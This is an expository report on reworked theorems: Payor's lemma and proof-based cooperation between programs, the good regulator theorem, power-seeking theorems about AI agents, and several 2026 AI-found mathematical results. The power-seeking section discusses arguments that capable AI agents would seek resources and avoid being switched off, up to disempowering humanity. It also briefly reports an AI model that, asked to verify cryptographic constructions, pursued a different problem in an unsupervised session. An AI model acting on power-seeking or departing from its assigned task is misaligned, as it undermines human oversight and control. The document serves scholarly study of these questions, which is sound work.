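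These programs search through infinitely many possible proofs, which no real program can do. Andrew Critch (2019), then at MIRI, proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited resources, first released in 2016. Here □x means that x has a proof below some length, and one has to track how much each rule lengthens a proof. He showed that programs with a high enough limit on proof length can still cooperate with each other, and never cooperate with a program that defects.

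### Payor's lemma

Critch published the lemma in February 2023 in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. The lemma states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". In *Comparing Payor and Löb* (2025), the alignment theorist Abram Demski calls □x → x "reliability", so we will call a group reliable if a proof that everyone cooperates would mean that everyone does. The whole proof is as follows.

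| Step | PA proves | Why | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | True whatever x is | If everyone cooperates, the group is reliable. |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Necessitation and distributivity, from step 1 | If it is provable that everyone cooperates, it is provable that the group is reliable. |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Assumption | If it is provable that the group is reliable, everyone cooperates. |
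| 4 | □x → x | Steps 2 and 3 | The group is reliable. |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | Necessitation, from step 4 | It is provable that the group is reliable. |
| 6 | x | Steps 3 and 5 | Everyone cooperates. |

The proof of Payor's lemma has no auxiliary sentence ψ and doesn't use internal necessitation. The self-reference comes from the programs instead. Their code refers to proofs about what they themselves will do, so x already has the circular structure that ψ provides in Löb's proof.

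The lemma originally assumed that □(□x → x) and x were equivalent. Critch then noticed that the proof uses only the implication from □(□x → x) to x, and dropped the converse. The lemma therefore still applies if the programs also cooperate for other reasons.

Critch's theorem about groups follows almost immediately from Payor's lemma. Take three programs, each with its own proof system, which may be stronger than PA. Let E mean that all three cooperate, and let □E now mean that all three systems prove E. Each program cooperates if its own system proves □E → E. If all three systems prove this, all three programs cooperate, so □(□E → E) → E. By the lemma, E is a theorem. The argument works for any number of programs.

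Critch estimated that this route is about three times as efficient, with roughly six lines of logic against 18 for a proof that starts by proving Löb's theorem. The ratio depends on how much goes on each line, and the proof of Löb's theorem above takes only eight lines. The shorter length also matters less to human readers, who can cite Löb's theorem without proving it again. It could matter more for programs with limited resources, since a shorter proof should let them cooperate after a shorter search. When asked about this, Critch sketched a bounded version of the lemma in the comments but said he had not worked out the calculations precisely.

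### How the lemma differs from Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem implies Payor's lemma. Step 4 of the table is □x → x, which is all Löb's theorem requires, so the proof could stop there and cite the theorem. The reverse fails, because the lemma's assumption is stronger. Someone who knows only that PA proves □x → x can derive □(□x → x) by necessitation, but has no way to get from there to x.

Changing the meaning of the box shows that the lemma's proof cannot be extended to prove Löb's theorem. Suppose □x means "x is true". All three rules still hold, but □x → x now holds for every x, including false ones, so Löb's theorem fails. Payor's lemma survives because its assumption becomes (x → x) → x, which is equivalent to x. Löb's theorem also requires the sentence ψ, which cannot exist under this meaning when x is false, because it would have to be equivalent to its own negation.

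Payor had hoped to get further away from Löb's theorem. In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, posted in March 2023, he described five ways to make programs cooperate. The tidiest one for groups uses a shared process X that all the members trust. Each member cooperates if it is provable that X activates, and X activates if it can prove that its own provable activation would make everyone cooperate. X can prove this directly from the members' code, so it activates and everyone cooperates. Payor warned that such a central process is easier to manipulate than a group whose members each do their own checking.

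By the end of the post he had noticed that "the core mechanism really does echo Löb's theorem", and he demonstrated this by proving Löb's theorem with a sentence X equivalent to □(X → x). This proof uses both of the things that the lemma avoids. He later added that he thought his constructions were better founded than the approach based on Löb, but had no good account of why.

### The new program was FairBot

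For two players, the lemma suggests a program that cooperates exactly when it can prove that if its own cooperation is provable, then its opponent cooperates (A ↔ □(□A → B)). *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* describes this as cooperating exactly when the program can prove that its opponent won't betray it, where betrayal means defecting even though the program's cooperation is provable.

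Suppose two such programs meet, and there is a proof that A cooperates. Betraying B would require A to defect, so there is also a proof that A doesn't betray B, and B therefore cooperates. This shows that B never betrays A. The same reasoning works in PA, so A finds the proof it needs and cooperates. By symmetry, B cooperates too. The argument doesn't use Löb's theorem, and a reader can imagine thinking this way.

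In 2026, however, *Is there only one FairBot?* noted that Payor's condition is equivalent to FairBot's, so the new program is the same as the old one. If A cooperates, PA has proved □A → B. PA can verify that A will find this proof, so it also proves that A's cooperation is provable (□A), and therefore proves B. So A cooperates only when B's cooperation is provable. Conversely, a proof of B is also a proof of □A → B, so A cooperates whenever B's cooperation is provable.

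Showing that every FairBot satisfies Payor's condition still requires Löb's theorem, but someone who starts from the new definition does not need it. In the terms used for the mathematical cases, the lemma is a new theorem, while the two-player program it suggested is a re-presentation of FairBot.

The new definition is easier to reason with. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (March 2026), by a pseudonymous LessWrong author, uses possible worlds, where □x is true in a world if x is true in every world visible from it. Suppose A defects in the real world. Then in some visible world there is a proof that A cooperates, but B defects. Since B defects there, A must defect in some world visible from that one. But the proof guarantees that A cooperates in every world visible from there, which is a contradiction.

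The argument goes two worlds deep. The author interprets the first world as A's simulation of B, and the second as the simulated B's simulation of A. With FairBot's original definition, the author had to go four worlds deep and could not give those worlds a natural interpretation. *How to read tableaux* (July 2026) shows the four-world proof as a diagram, partly to make the point "look how awful this is".

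The author had hoped that this would also lead to better programs, but so far it hasn't. FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 points by defecting. The MIRI researchers' PrudentBot exploits such programs and still cooperates with FairBot. It checks that PA proves the opponent will cooperate with it, and that PA together with the assumption "PA is consistent" proves the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. Several people have found the second check artificial.

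In the comments on the March post, the author proposed a PrudentBot in Payor's style. It would cooperate if it could prove that its opponent cooperates given a proof that PrudentBot cooperates, and defects given a proof that PrudentBot defects. This fails against FairBot, which defects only if there is no proof that PrudentBot cooperates. To derive the absence of such a proof from a proof that PrudentBot defects, PA would have to rule out proving both, which it can't do because it cannot prove its own consistency. The author called the problem apparently fatal. Payor suggested a version that searches for proofs up to carefully chosen lengths, but said he had not properly checked it.

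Some programs similar to FairBot are not equivalent to it. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?*, working with the AI model Claude, described a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. This program cooperates with itself and no opponent can exploit it, but PrudentBot defects against it while cooperating with FairBot.

### From proof to probability

Real agents are seldom certain of anything, so a more useful theory would replace "provable" with "very probable". Löb's theorem fails under this replacement. Let □x mean that an agent gives x a probability above 90%. Suppose x is "it will rain tomorrow", and the agent gives x a probability of 1% and knows that it does. The agent is then certain that □x → x, because it knows □x is false. If Löb's theorem held, the agent would also have to be certain of rain.

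The proof of Löb's theorem fails for probabilities because distributivity does not hold for them. An agent that gives both x and x → y a probability of 91% may give y only 82%, which is below the threshold. Payor's proof uses distributivity only in step 2. Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, which appeared in March 2023, six weeks after Critch's post, replaces it there with a weaker rule. If x → y is a theorem, then so is □x → □y. This rule is plausible for probabilities because y is at least as probable as x whenever x → y is a theorem. Given this rule and necessitation, all six steps of Payor's proof are valid.

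Demski was not sure that any sensible theory obeys these rules. The agent assigns probabilities to sentences in a language that it also uses to reason about those probabilities, which allows sentences such as "this sentence has a probability below 90%". Giving every sentence probability 1 satisfies the rules, but such an agent would be useless. Demski did not know whether the rules remain consistent once one excludes this case.

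Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, proposed an answer using a system by Paul Christiano and others. If a sentence's probability lies strictly between two fractions, the system is certain that it does. Kumar argued that both rules hold in this system, and derived a version of Critch's group theorem in which the members need different degrees of confidence. If three agents require 70%, 80% and 90%, the shared condition uses 90%, which satisfies all of them. The system's probabilities are uncomputable, so it describes an ideal agent that no one could build.

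In October 2024, Kumar added a note to the post in which he calls the framing "somewhat confused" and asks readers not to take it literally, though he stands by some of the core intuitions. He does not identify a particular faulty step. Until someone restates the result carefully, it seems safer to treat the probabilistic lemma as a promising idea than as an established theorem about agents.

In 2025 Demski turned to another problem with Critch's rule, which applies only to games where "cooperate" already has a meaning. An agent based on Löb's theorem can be more general. For each action, it looks for the best consequence it can prove by assuming it takes that action, then takes the action with the best result. But this approach is fragile, because slight differences between proof systems can determine whether agents cooperate, even when the agents are nearly sure both systems are sound.

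Demski tried to construct a similar procedure from Payor's lemma. For ordinary provability the two procedures are closely related, since Löb's theorem makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x. With probabilities this equivalence fails, so a procedure based on Payor's lemma might do something the older one cannot. He had not found such a procedure and was not sure he had the right analogy.

### What has been built on the lemma

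Little work has followed from Payor's lemma so far. LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* page, last edited in May 2026, lists seven posts, including Critch's original, his explanation of it in ordinary language, and the ones by Demski and Kumar. The list omits Payor's constructions and the posts of summer 2026, but the body of work is still small with them included. Later authors took from the lemma a definition that makes FairBot's behaviour easier to understand and the observation that weak distributivity is enough. Nobody has yet used the lemma to prove something about cooperating programs that could not be proved before.

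For ordinary provability, Löb's theorem could have been used to prove all of these results. Critch's group theorem follows from it once the proof reaches step 4, and the two-player program is the same as FairBot. Because the derivation takes only one line, it is much better evidence than we usually have about what an old proof could have done. The exception is the probabilistic version, which is unfinished and where Löb's theorem is not available.

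FairBot came 59 years after Löb's theorem, and Payor's lemma came nine years after FairBot. The first attempt to extend the lemma came six weeks later, but after more than three and a half years there is still no decision procedure based on it. That is a short time compared with the 25 years before Razborov's encoding was applied to sunflowers. The field is also very small, and a handful of people wrote nearly all of the posts, so the lack of later results may partly reflect how few people have tried.

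## The good regulator and power-seeking theorems: what restating them revealed

Löb's theorem was not in doubt when Payor looked for a way around it, but alignment theorists have also restated results whose meaning was less clear. One is the good regulator theorem, published in 1970 under a title that overstates what was proved. The other is a set of theorems, first released in 2019, about whether agents would tend to seek power across many different goals.

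### What Conant and Ashby proved

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) asked whether designing a regulator, such as a system for managing air traffic, requires making a model of the thing it regulates. Their setup has three variables: the system's state S, which varies at random with fixed probabilities; the regulator's action R; and the outcome Z, which depends only on R and S. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

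Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome Z. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is the sum of p·log₂(1/p) over their probabilities p, and it is 0 when one outcome is certain. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator takes a fixed action in each state, so the action R is a function of the state S. Conant and Ashby call such a function a model of the system.

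The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome, z₂. Suppose also that z₁ is at least as likely overall as z₂. If the regulator always took the first of these actions instead of the second, the two probabilities would become more unequal, which lowers the entropy. The regulator was therefore not optimal after all. So in each state, every action that an optimal regulator takes must lead to the same outcome.
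2. If several actions lead to the same outcome, choosing among them at random is "unnecessarily complex". We can pick one of them for each state without changing the entropy.

Suppose the weather is equally likely to be cold or hot, and the regulator controls the temperature of a room. The table shows the outcome of each action.

| Weather | Heater | Cooler | Shutters | Furnace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
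| Cold | mild | freezing | mild | sweltering |
| Hot | sweltering | mild | mild | sweltering |

Suppose a regulator has only the heater and the cooler. If it uses the heater on cold days and tosses a coin on hot days, the room is mild 75% of the time and sweltering 25% of the time, and the entropy is about 0.81 bits. If it instead always uses the cooler on hot days, the room is always mild, the entropy is 0, and anyone who sees which machine is running knows the weather.

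If the regulator also has shutters, it can close them every day, and the entropy is again 0. A constant action is mathematically a function of the weather, so this regulator also counts as a model, although its behaviour contains no information about the weather. Running the furnace every day is just as good by this definition, because entropy doesn't depend on which outcome is certain.

### Where the theorem falls short of its title

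Conant and Ashby concluded that their theorem changes the status of model-making "from optional to compulsory", and that the brain must work by modelling its environment. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that this is false if making a model has its usual sense of working out a system's variables or structure from information about them. He thinks Conant and Ashby's paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen in mathematics.

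The shutters example shows that the definition of a model is too weak. The proof also lets the regulator see S directly, so a regulator that simply copies S would count as a model, even though it has nothing to work out. The title is about every good regulator, but the theorem covers only the simplest ones. Conant and Ashby admit this in their first comment on the proof, where they write that some optimal regulators are needlessly complex and are not models.

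The original paper is hard to read, which probably helped its title spread. In *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood (2024) reports that the paper has over 1,700 citations and that the best explanation he could find was a 44-page primer from a defunct website. His post restates the theorem in standard notation and includes a worked example. He concludes that the theorem is a neat result about random variables and entropy that tells us little about models.

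Academic researchers have since accepted the correction. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues write that the 1970 paper does not strictly prove the claim in its title "even in its own terms", and credit blog posts by John Baez in 2016 and Wentworth in 2021 with noticing this. The correction required no new mathematics and the proof is about a page long, so a careful reader could have made the same objections in 1970.

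### An assumption that does force a model

Wentworth repaired the theorem in stages. He first let the regulator see an observation X instead of S. If X determines S, the old proof still works, and the regulator's action is a function of S although it never sees S. For the case where X gives only partial information, he replaced entropy with expected utility. Two observations that imply the same probabilities for S then present the regulator with the same decision, so the action of a regulator without needless variation depends only on those probabilities.

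He was not sure whether this also holds for minimum entropy, where the best action after one observation can depend on what the regulator does after others. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proved that it does. He posted the proof less than seven weeks after his explanation of the original theorem, and it follows the same outline. The result is small, but it's an unusually direct case of someone restating a proof and then extending it.

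Harwood stresses that these versions describe only a regulator's behaviour, so it may act as if it had calculated the probabilities without having done so. A reader of his post asked for a practical example, pointing out that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling anything. Harwood replied that the setup is a toy model and that he probably couldn't find an example that met all the reader's objections.

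Wentworth's last version does apply to the regulator's internal workings. Suppose the regulator sees a forecast in the morning, acts at noon, and can keep only a short note in between. One forecast implies a 60% chance of hot weather and another implies 90%. If the only choice at noon is between the heater and the cooler, with 1 point for a mild room, the cooler is better after both forecasts, so the note can be the same for both.

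Now suppose that on some days a message at noon offers another option, worth a guaranteed 0.75 points. The regulator should accept it after the 60% forecast, because the cooler is then worth only 0.6 points on average, and refuse it after the 90% forecast, because the cooler is then worth 0.9. Since the regulator doesn't know in the morning which choice it will face, the note has to be different for the two forecasts. It can still be the same for two differently worded forecasts that both imply 90%.

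Wentworth assumes that the regulator acts optimally, that information arrives in at least two stages, and that the regulator stores as little as it can without acting worse. The crucial extra assumption is that the later information can select among many tasks, so that for any two observations that imply different probabilities for S, at least one task has a different best action. Under these assumptions, what the regulator stores corresponds exactly to the probabilities of the states of S.

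The theorem's conclusion follows mostly from its assumption about tasks, which comes close to requiring that every difference in the probabilities matters. That makes the theorem less surprising, but also more useful than the old one, because we can check whether a particular regulator meets the condition, which a thermostat with one fixed task does not. The theorem also doesn't specify how the regulator encodes the probabilities, so the stored information need not resemble the system's parts.

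Virgo and colleagues repaired the theorem differently. They define a good regulator as one that can keep itself and its environment within a chosen set of good states, if they start in a suitable state. They prove that an observer can interpret any such regulator in their setting as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. However, the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend on the observer's interpretation as much as on the regulator.

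### World models from many goals

A theorem from Google DeepMind is closer to what people had wanted from the original. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with finitely many states, where the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state. The agent can see the current state and is given goals, each of which is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. They assume that for every goal with at most n sub-goals in sequence, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

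They prove that anyone who can query the agent's policy can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, we give the agent either-or goals and observe its choices. Suppose a door opens 30% of the time when pushed. The agent succeeds if it presses a left button and the door then opens at most k times in 100 pushes, or if it presses a right button and the door then opens more than k times. A perfect agent presses the button with the better chance of success, which is the right button for k = 29 and the left for k = 30. We can infer from the switch at 30 that the door opens about 30% of the time, even if we have never seen the door.

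An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so the error bound depends on δ. If the agent can handle up to 201 sub-goals with δ = 0.1, the bound for this door is about 5 percentage points. The bound shrinks as the number of sub-goals the agent can handle grows, so even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it keeps some minimum competence at very long tasks.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents that broke the assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

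Conant and Ashby count a function from states to actions as a model, whereas Richens and colleagues recover predictions of what each action will do. They object that Conant and Ashby's function could be constant, as it is for the regulator that always closes the shutters. Their agent also needs to be competent at many goals, but not optimal. As in Wentworth's version, the variety of tasks forces the agent to have the information. They prove in a second theorem that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal without containing any of it.

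The theorem is still about behaviour, since it shows that the policy contains the information but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also assumes that the agent never randomises and sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, although the result for randomising agents requires δ < 1/2. It also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

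Wentworth's post probably helped prepare for Richens and colleagues' proof, but they do not derive it from his. Conant and Ashby's proof could not have led to theirs either, because it covers only one task and includes nothing about how states change over time.

### Power as a range of options

The second restatement concerns an argument, older than the theorems, that capable agents with very different goals would all tend to seek money, resources and survival, since these help with almost any goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized this argument for Markov decision processes, which are environments like the one above, with a reward for each state. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that earns the most reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

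In the power-seeking theorems, a state's power is the reward, suitably scaled, that an optimal agent could get from then on, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it picks gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4.

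Their theorems compare two actions. If the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after the other, then most reward functions favour the action with more options. "Most" here means that if we take any reward function and consider every way of redistributing its values among the states, at least as many of the resulting functions strictly favour the action with more options as strictly favour the other. Being switched off usually leaves an agent with very few options, so most reward functions in this sense favour staying on.

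In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner said he would soften the language of his previous post on his early results. He explained that one link between power and the actions agents tend to take was "a bit tautological", because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable.

A larger limitation was that the theorems were about optimal policies, which nobody can compute for a realistic environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that optimality was not needed.

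### Counting with one ghost and two pieces of fruit

Their example is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three endings. Pac-Man can die immediately to a ghost, or survive and eat a cherry or an apple. We assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings in all six possible ways. The last two columns show what an agent does if it always picks the most valuable ending and if it always picks the least valuable one.

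| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Picks the best | Picks the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost | apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost | cherry |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | ghost |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | ghost |

The optimal agent survives in four of the six cases, and so does an agent that always picks the worst ending. An agent that picks the best ending 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time is also more likely to survive than to die in four of the six cases. An agent that ignores the values and picks an ending at random survives with probability 2/3 in all six. The result fails for an agent that always goes to the ghost, because changing the values doesn't affect what it does.

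The property that matters is *retargetability*. Let A be the smaller set of outcomes (the ghost) and B the larger one (the fruit). The agent is retargetable from A to B if a fixed swap of values turns every setting of the values that makes it favour A into one that makes it favour B. Different settings remain different after the swap, so the agent favours B under at least as many settings as it favours A.

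If n different swaps each turn settings that favour A into settings that favour B, and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. In the example, we can swap the ghost's value with the cherry's or with the apple's. These two swaps turn the two settings that favour the ghost into four different settings that favour fruit.

This argument no longer uses the optimal policy, the reward function or the finite decision process. The "settings" can be any parameters that influence a decision, including the rewards used to train an agent. The new version also gives a number, n, where the earlier theorems guaranteed only that B does at least as well as A. In this report's terms, the new version is a simplification, because its main idea, permuting the values, was already in the earlier paper. Turner and Tadepalli describe their work as abstracting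 those arguments away from optimal decisions.

The example also shows how much the result depends on how we count outcomes. If the game had ten distinguishable ways of dying and the same two pieces of fruit, an optimal agent would prefer some form of death in 10 out of 12 cases on average. The original theorems count outcomes in a similar way, but their technical definitions make this harder to notice.

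### What follows for trained systems

Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods will be more retargetable. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to train an agent that leaves the first room, so changing the reward cannot get the agent out of it. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much more of the game, so changing the reward can change where the agent goes. Turner and Tadepalli predict that sufficiently advanced training would, for most reward settings, produce agents that seek power in the real world. They call parts of this argument speculative.

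The weakest part of the argument is the step from "most settings" to a particular trained system. Developers choose rewards for a purpose rather than at random from all possible rearrangements. If they used only the two settings that give the ghost a value of 10, the optimal agent would always die, and the theorem would still be true. To predict what a real system will do, we need to know which goals training tends to produce, and the theorems do not cover that.

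The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed criticism, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that the theorems do not establish the third claim, which arguments for existential risk depend on.

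Thorstad concentrates on the theorems about optimal policies and expects many of his points to apply to the later theorems. This seems right for his main distinction. Retargetability extends the results to many more kinds of agent, but they still compare a larger set of outcomes with a smaller one. Pac-Man harms no one else by avoiding a ghost, and how much power an agent would seek at others' expense is a separate question. Tarsney (2025) reaches a more favourable verdict in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, using a different formal framework. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks the claim may have limited value for prediction.

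Turner and Tadepalli accept several of these limits. They write that their results do not prove that people will build misaligned agents that seek power, and give no cause for concern if a system shares human interests or its decisions are not retargetable. The results also seem less worrying if one can retarget a system's immediate actions but not the final outcomes. In a footnote, they add that they use "reward function" loosely for a trained agent's goals, and cite another 2022 piece by Turner, which argues that reward changes a network during training without necessarily becoming what the network tries to maximise. This is a substantial concession, because the original theorems assume an agent that maximises reward and so may not describe trained systems well.

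### A correction and a generalisation

Restating the good regulator theorem showed that it proved less than people believed. To get a real conclusion about models, Wentworth had to add an assumption about the variety of tasks, so his final version is a new theorem. By contrast, restating the power-seeking theorems showed that their proof covered more cases than originally claimed. Turner and Tadepalli removed assumptions that the counting argument had never needed.

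The generalisation answered the objection that real agents are not optimal, but it also complicated the original argument about power. An agent that always picks the worst ending avoids the ghost just as often as the optimal one, so the tendency comes from the number of outcomes on each side and does not require an agent to be good at achieving its goals. Competence still matters for whether training can direct an agent to those outcomes at all.

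The delays were also very different. Baez's post came 46 years after Conant and Ashby's paper and Wentworth's came 51 years after, although both could have made their objections from the page of proof in the original paper. Turner, an author of both power-seeking papers, generalised his theorems within three years of their first release.

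## AI-found results of 2026 and the people who reworked them

The good regulator theorem went uncorrected for decades, but in 2026 mathematicians often reworked AI-found results within days or weeks. The three results below were correct but hard to learn from as first written, so people rewrote them mainly to find out why they worked.

### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes n complex numbers to n others by polynomial formulas. Its Jacobian determinant at a point is a number calculated from the map's partial derivatives there. If this number is not zero, the map has an inverse near that point. The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to a 1939 paper by Ott-Heinrich Keller, is that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map has a polynomial inverse. For example, the map that takes (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has determinant 1, and its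 inverse takes (x, y) to (x, y − x²).

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample with three variables. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's AI models, with work that led to the map. It takes (x, y, z) to these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A short calculation confirms this. Lean checks appeared the same day. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies the map in Isabelle, another proof assistant. It also gives counterexamples in every higher dimension by adding variables that the map leaves unchanged. The conjecture is still open for two variables.

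The calculation does not explain why such a map exists. The Jacobian determinant of three polynomials of degree seven can have degree 18, so more than 1,300 of its coefficients have to vanish, but the polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Others soon found a geometric explanation. On 21 July Terence Tao posted *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new, to explain the counterexample with fewer apparent miracles and little algebraic geometry.

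Tao's version starts by multiplying a linear polynomial, L = as + bt, by a quadratic one, Q = cs² + dst + et², which gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them can be L, with the product of the other two as Q. At least three different pairs therefore give the same cubic, so this multiplication is not reversible.

Near any particular pair, however, one can. If L and Q have no root in common, a small change in the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so it remains clear which root came from L. The only remaining freedom is to multiply L by some number and divide Q by it. Tao removes this freedom by fixing the resultant of L and Q, which is zero exactly when they share a root, to be 1. He also allows only cubics in which the coefficient of s²t is 1, which leaves three coefficients to vary. The pairs (L, Q) then have to satisfy two equations:

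a²e − abd + b²c = 1 and ad + bc = 1.

A counterexample requires describing all these pairs by three freely chosen numbers, with polynomial formulas in both directions. If a is not 0, b and c can be chosen freely, and they determine d and e. If a is 0, the equations become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, which force b = c = 1 and leave d and e free. Each value of a therefore leaves two numbers free. Tao found formulas that fit these cases together, and multiplication then becomes Alpöge's map, apart from trivial changes of variable.

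The three points with the same image are now easy to understand, because they correspond to the three ways of splitting s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2).

| Point (x, y, z) | L | Q |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | s² − t²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 | st + t²/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −s − t/2 | −st + t²/2 |

The constant determinant is no longer surprising either. One can reverse the map near every point, so its determinant is never zero, and a polynomial in complex variables that is never zero must be constant. Tao verified by calculation that the pairs have such a simple description, but he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why they do.

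Tao's post gives a proof by another method, replacing a calculation with an argument about factors. It is too early to tell whether it will lead to new theorems, and at least one later paper did not use it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found simple conditions that determine which products of variables appear in the map, but described the coefficients as still unexplained, although Tao's construction already produces them.

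### The unit distance conjecture

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1/5, a typical point has 12 others at distance 1, four along the grid lines and eight more because 3² + 4² = 5². This gives about 6n pairs. Paul Erdős showed in 1946 that with well-chosen finer grids the number of pairs per point grows without limit, though more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0 the number of pairs is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

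An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 by showing that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers and others checked the proof, simplified it and put it in context. *an openai model solved famous math* (2026) quotes Gowers, who called the result a milestone in AI mathematics, and Daniel Litt, who wrote that it was the first result an AI had produced on its own that he found exciting in itself.

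OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the disproof has already inspired further work in both fields. This is the company's own assessment, and the original proof could have inspired that work as easily as the simplified one.

### Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths

The rework of the third result is much better documented. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes about n² steps. Finding the shortest path between every pair of points in an n-point network takes about n³ steps. Nobody had lowered either exponent, and computer scientists had assumed that nobody could. Working from that assumption, they used reductions, which turn one problem into another, to show that many other problems must be hard too.

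An internal Anthropic model refuted both assumptions after an employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions based on a related problem. In a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input, it instead found a fast algorithm for that problem. Anthropic shared the algorithm with two specialists in September. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. This matters in theory because it shows that the exponents can be lowered at all. For a trillion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves only about 2% of the steps, even ignoring constant factors, which are enormous.

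The new algorithm multiplies an N by D matrix by a D by N matrix, where D is much smaller than N, but computes only the requested entries. Computing these entries separately takes about D steps each, and writing down the whole product takes N² steps. When about N²/√D entries are requested, the new algorithm is faster than both. It uses a recursive method for computing the whole product, but skips every branch that doesn't contribute to a requested entry.

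This works only if the wanted entries share most of their intermediate results. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. Claude succeeded with an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981.

The version that Alman and Vassilevska Williams received proved only that a randomised algorithm exists, and it included a new reduction where known ones were enough. They used the known reductions, removed the randomness for whole-number inputs and explained the method without the specialised language of tensors. They also left out more complicated algorithms with slightly better exponents, which they had generated with Claude.

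Their rework also produced new theorems. They turned the algorithm into a data structure that processes the two matrices once and then quickly computes any single entry on request, without needing to know in advance which entries will be requested. With it they disproved three conjectures from 2019 about multiplying a matrix by vectors that arrive one at a time, at least when the matrices are thin enough. Their main algorithm is essentially the one Claude found, so the original could probably have supported this step too, but Claude had not connected it to the conjectures, which the two specialists knew.

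Researchers designed the known reductions to show that if 3SUM or shortest paths was hard, other problems were too. The same reductions now also give faster algorithms for dozens of problems, including comparing two trees and finding the best way to fill a knapsack. These gains depend on the new algorithm but not on how well anyone explains it.

A second simplification, Karingula and Lovett's *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), followed on 14 October. It replaced part of the argument with an explicit rule. When D is 2, each entry has the form p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ and normally takes two multiplications. The rule obtains it by adding six products and subtracting a seventh. The six come from a common pool in which k entries share each product, so the pool contains only 6/k products per entry. Counting the seventh product, this makes about 1.07 multiplications per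 entry instead of two for k = 81, the smallest value the theorem allows. Repeating the rule handles larger values of D.

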